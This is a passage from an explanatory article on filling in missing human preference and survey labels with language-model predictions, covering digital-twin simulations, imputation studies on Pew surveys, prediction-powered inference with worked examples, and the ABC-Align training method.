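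Some results suggest that models can predict answers people haven't given. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier study that used two-hour interviews to build language-model simulations of more than 1,000 people. The simulations had a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, so if people repeated their own answers 80% of the time, the simulations would match their answers 68% of the time.

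However, a model can be highly accurate without knowing anything about the individual. If 80% of people give the same answer, a model that always predicts this answer will be right 80% of the time. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* found an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts. These simulations were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that predicted answers to personality questionnaires often stayed close to the population average or to the model's defaults. GPT-4 was a partial exception.

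A model that pools everyone's answers assigns the majority's view to people who may not share it. Suppose 900 younger users and 100 older users compare two responses. Of the younger users, 80% prefer A, compared with 30% of the older ones, so A gets 75% of the votes. Another 400 older users don't answer. If their preferences match those of the older users who answered, 120 of them prefer A.

| Labels for the 400 who didn't answer | Labels for A | A's share of all 1,400 |
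|---|---|---|
| Their actual preferences | 120 | 62% |
| Soft label from the pooled model (0.75) | 300 | 75% |
| Likelier winner from the pooled model | 400 | 82% |
| Likelier winner for older users | 0 | 54% |

Telling the model each user's age and recording the likelier winner replaces one majority view with another, because the labels don't reflect the 120 older users who prefer A. A soft label of 0.3 would give the correct total but wouldn't identify those 120 people.

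Lowmanstone and colleagues measured this kind of loss in six datasets, on subjects such as hate speech, politeness and social norms. They filled in every missing annotation with neural collaborative filtering, a recommendation method that finds patterns linking annotators and their labels. The variance of the labels fell in all six datasets, so the predicted annotators were more alike than the real ones. The share of labels that differed from the majority usually fell too, by about 11 percentage points in the sentiment dataset. That share rose in two datasets, including the one on politeness, perhaps because predictions on a 25-point scale can cluster closely without matching exactly.

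Training on the filled-in datasets generally made a later model worse at predicting human labels. But adding inferred examples to a prompt helped ChatGPT predict the answers of the 30 annotators with the fewest labels in each dataset. This result partly supports the argument from coverage, though the inferred labels served only as hints for predicting real answers, which is a more modest use than counting them as those annotators' views.

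### Errors that more labels cannot remove

Random mistakes partly cancel out as the number of labels grows, unlike mistakes in the same direction. Suppose people prefer A in 48% of unanswered pairs. A model that favours long responses labels A as preferred in 53% of them. Another model reverses the correct label at random 10% of the time, so it labels A as preferred in 48.4%. The table shows the 95% intervals an analyst would calculate by treating the inferred labels as human ones.

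| Inferred labels | Model that favours long responses | Model with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43–63% | 39–58% |
| 1,000 | 50–56% | 45–52% |
| 10,000 | 52–54% | 47–49% |

With 100 labels, the biased model's interval still includes the true value, but with 10,000 the analyst would confidently report that most people prefer A. The random mistakes pull the share slightly towards 50%, which makes the preference look weaker but doesn't reverse it.

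Language models can err systematically when good qualities conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate, where an annotator must decide whether accuracy, referral to a doctor or reassurance matters most. The researchers found that reward models fitted to human preferences could closely mirror how annotators balanced such principles, but off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, differed significantly from people. Newer models may do better, but a judge that gives referrals more weight than annotators do will tend to err in the same direction on many medical prompts.

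Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested imputation on Pew Research Center surveys. They took 500 respondents at a time, deleted half the answers to one question, and had language models fill them in. From the completed data they estimated how closely the answer was related to political ideology, and calculated a 95% interval for the estimate. Such an interval should contain the value from the full survey about 95% of the time. The table shows how often it did, averaged over up to 140 questions.

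| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping incomplete records | 95.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Standard multiple imputation | 95.7% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, no examples | 63.6% | 59.6% | 68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 76.3% | 65.1% | 77.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.5% |

The examples, which were answers from similar respondents, helped a great deal. Even so, the better model did not beat standard multiple imputation, which took seconds on an ordinary computer instead of about 15 minutes on specialized chips. The rate also varied by topic. With 100 examples, it fell to 76% for gpt-oss-120b and 50% for Qwen3-30B on their worst surveys. The lowest values were on race in America and on gender and leadership. In a check that repeated the simulation for two questions, Qwen's intervals failed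 because its answers were biased, not because the intervals were too narrow for the sampling variation.

The researchers deliberately chose questions for which non-randomly missing answers caused large errors, and larger language models might do better. They also studied single survey answers rather than pairwise comparisons. Still, these results make it risky to assume that a language model's knowledge of public opinion can replace missing answers, especially on divisive subjects.

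### Training, evaluating and reporting

Accurate predictions are not always enough, because different uses are sensitive to different errors. In Holtdirk and colleagues' experiments, when the missing answers were ignorable, the MICE Forest method predicted individual answers best, but its intervals contained the correct value only 80% to 85% of the time.

Training a model is the easiest use of inferred labels to defend, because the developer can tolerate some wrong labels if people end up preferring the new model's responses. The developer has to test this against human judgments, since agreement with more inferred labels would mainly show that the new model had copied the model that inferred them. The defence is weaker when the size of the reward difference matters.

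In evaluation, labels help decide which of two models is better, so a judge that favours long responses gives the wordier model an advantage that more comparisons won't remove. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) considers a dataset of about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbots. GPT-4-1106-Preview, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, appears in 5,360 of them and wins about 76%. The paper tests whether language-model labels can help estimate that win rate from fewer human labels, using a classifier to predict when the language model and a person will agree. The language model's labels are useful here only as far as the researchers can check them against human labels.

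A claim about what people want needs answers from those people. Suppose a developer collects 200 human votes, adds 800 inferred ones and reports that "60% of 1,000 users prefer A". The percentage might be right, but 800 of those users never voted. The claim also leaves out anyone who was indifferent or refused to answer, and a reader might care about those people as much as about which option won. An honest report would give the result for the 200 users who answered and label the model's result for the other 800 as an estimate.

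### Marking where a label came from

Developers can prevent much of this confusion by storing the human answer and the model's prediction in separate columns. The rows below show this for three of the cat-name comparisons, with invented predictions.

| Pair | Human answer | Status | Predicted chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Smoky | Tie | Answered | 0.55 |
| Ash, Flint | None | Skipped | 0.70 |
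| Ash, Pebble | None | Never shown | 0.64 |

The dataset should also record the model and version that made each prediction, so that later users can replace the predictions without changing the human answers.

*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) uses a simple "contribution mask" to record which annotators labelled each text. The program calculates vote shares from those annotators only. If two annotators choose "joy" and a third gives no label, the share for joy is 100%. Counting the missing label as "no emotion" would reduce the share to 67%.

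*BayesJudge* models human and language-model labels differently, though both inform its estimate for each pair. Each human rater has a table of probabilities for recording a given verdict (first, tie or second) as each possible answer. Each language-model judge has a term for favouring one position, which changes sign when the responses swap places. This term would not correct a judge's preference for long responses, and detecting that preference requires human labels on the same pairs.

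The developer should choose the test set at random from the human labels before filling in any missing labels. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the preferences of people who refuse to answer, because the test set doesn't include them.

### Correcting predictions with a random human sample

A random sample of human labels can also correct the average of a model's predictions. Let y be 1 if a person prefers response A and 0 if they prefer B, and let f be the model's prediction of y. For every pair, y = f + (y − f). The average of y over all pairs therefore equals the average prediction plus the average error. The developer can calculate the average prediction exactly and estimate the average error from the pairs that people labelled:

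estimate = mean of f on all pairs + mean of (y − f) on labelled pairs

If the labelled pairs are a random sample, this estimate is correct on average, no matter how inaccurate the model is. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a model names A the winner in 68% of 10,000 pairs, and people label a random 200 of them.

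| | Person prefers A | Person prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Model names A | 110 | 30 |
| Model names B | 10 | 50 |

The model's error is −1 in 30 pairs and +1 in 10, so the average is −20/200, or −0.10. The estimate is 0.68 − 0.10 = 0.58. The human labels alone give a higher estimate, 0.60, but the model's label was A for 70% of the sample and only 68% of all pairs, which suggests the sample contained slightly too many pairs favouring A.

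The standard error is about 0.031, compared with 0.035 for the human labels alone. The predictions have done the work of about 47 extra human answers. A developer can often do better by giving them less weight, as Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ABC-Align*. The more general formula is:

estimate = mean of y on labelled pairs + λ · (mean of f on all pairs − mean of f on labelled pairs)

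| λ | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human labels only) | 0.600 | 0.035 | 200 |
| 0.62 | 0.588 | 0.028 | 298 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.031 | 247 |

If the predictions were unrelated to people's answers, setting λ = 1 would increase the standard error to 0.047, so the weight λ should depend on how useful the model is. For evaluation, Frankel and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels required by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges.

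The same formula can correct a tie rate. Let y be 1 for a declared tie and 0 otherwise. A model that never predicts ties has f = 0 for every pair, so the correction adds back the whole tie rate from the human sample. The model's predictions add no precision in this case, but the corrected estimate still includes the ties.

The developer can sample pairs unevenly for human labeling if they know each pair's chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) weights each human correction by the inverse of that chance. If close pairs were four times as likely as others to go to an annotator, each correction from a close pair would count a quarter as much as one from another pair. But the developer doesn't know the chance that a person will skip a pair. Holtdirk and colleagues note that prediction-powered inference remains biased when labels are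 missing not at random. In the example where a majority disappeared, correcting a model with the 66 volunteered votes would again produce the wrong winner.

The correction applies to an average and leaves individual labels unchanged. In the worked example, about 20% of the model's 10,000 labels still disagree with what a person would say, and the developer doesn't know which ones.

### ABC-Align

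Frankel and colleagues adapt this correction to training. Each training step changes the network in the gradient direction, the one that reduces the loss fastest. ABC-Align calculates three gradients: one from human labels, one from a model's labels on the same pairs, and one from the model's labels on other pairs. It adds them with weights a, 1 − a − b and b, respectively.

On average, the weights on model labels add up to 1 − a, so if model labels shift the gradient by an amount B, the combined gradient is off by (1 − a)B. Setting a = 1 removes this bias, as in ordinary prediction-powered training, while setting a = 0 and b = 1 uses only the model's labels on the other pairs. Some bias can be worth accepting because human labels are few and their gradient is noisy. With a = 1, adding more model labels can't reduce the variance below S/n, where n is the number of human labels in the step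 and S is the part of their variance that the model's labels can't explain.

With unlimited inferred labels, the best weight is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Suppose B² = 0.01 and S = 1. With 50 human labels, S/n is 0.02, so a is 0.33 and the expected squared error of the gradient is 0.0067, a third of the lowest error unbiased training can achieve. With 1,000 human labels, a rises to 0.91 and the advantage almost vanishes. Since B and S are unknown in practice, ABC-Align adjusts the weights during training. Accepting some bias in exchange for a lower expected error is reasonable when training a model that will be tested against human judgments. In a report on public preferences, it would mean knowingly moving the result towards the model-generated labels.

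The researchers first tested the method on an artificial task with 50 labelled pairs and 5,000 inferred labels. When the inferred labels were accurate, the method performed nearly as well as training on those labels alone. Its performance declined gradually as the inferred labels became more biased.

They then trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the Skywork preference dataset, keeping between 1% and 10% of the original labels. For most tests, they made the "inferred" labels by copying the hidden originals and reversing 5% to 20% of them at random. With 1% of the labels kept and 20% of the others reversed, ABC-Align's accuracy was 77%, compared with 70% for unbiased correction and 64% for training on the kept labels alone.

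Random reversals, which Frankel and colleagues describe as unbiased, are unbiased only about which response wins. They also make preferences look weaker. If 73% of people prefer a response (d = 1), reversing 20% of labels at random lowers its share to 64% and d to 0.57. Accuracy doesn't measure this change, so the tests provide little evidence about preference strength.

In a more realistic test, the researchers kept 5% of the original labels and used other reward models to supply the inferred ones. "Agreement" is how often the labelling model matched the original labels.

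| Labelling model | Agreement | Kept labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Random weights | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align was best in every row. In the last row, the labelling model had random weights and agreed with the original labels no more often than a coin flip, yet using its labels raised accuracy by five points. This gain can't come from information about people's preferences. ABC-Align may have made training more stable by damping noisy updates, or the difference may be chance. A separate experiment on the same dataset adds to the doubt. With 5% of the labels kept and only 10% of the others reversed, ABC-Align reached about 68%, well below the 77% it achieved with fewer and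 worse labels.

The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on UltraFeedback, again reversing 10% of the hidden labels. When they kept 5% of the original labels, accuracy was 72% for ABC-Align, 69% for unbiased correction and 64% for training on the kept labels alone. They call the kept labels human, although UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's scores. In a final experiment on school mathematics, an automatic check of the answers provided the trusted labels, and ABC-Align beat unbiased correction by 1.5 to 2 points.

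In the Skywork and UltraFeedback experiments, the researchers shuffled the dataset before deciding which labels to hide, so the labels were missing completely at random. ABC-Align's results therefore apply to pairs that a developer chose not to send to annotators, but provide no evidence about pairs that annotators saw and declined to judge.
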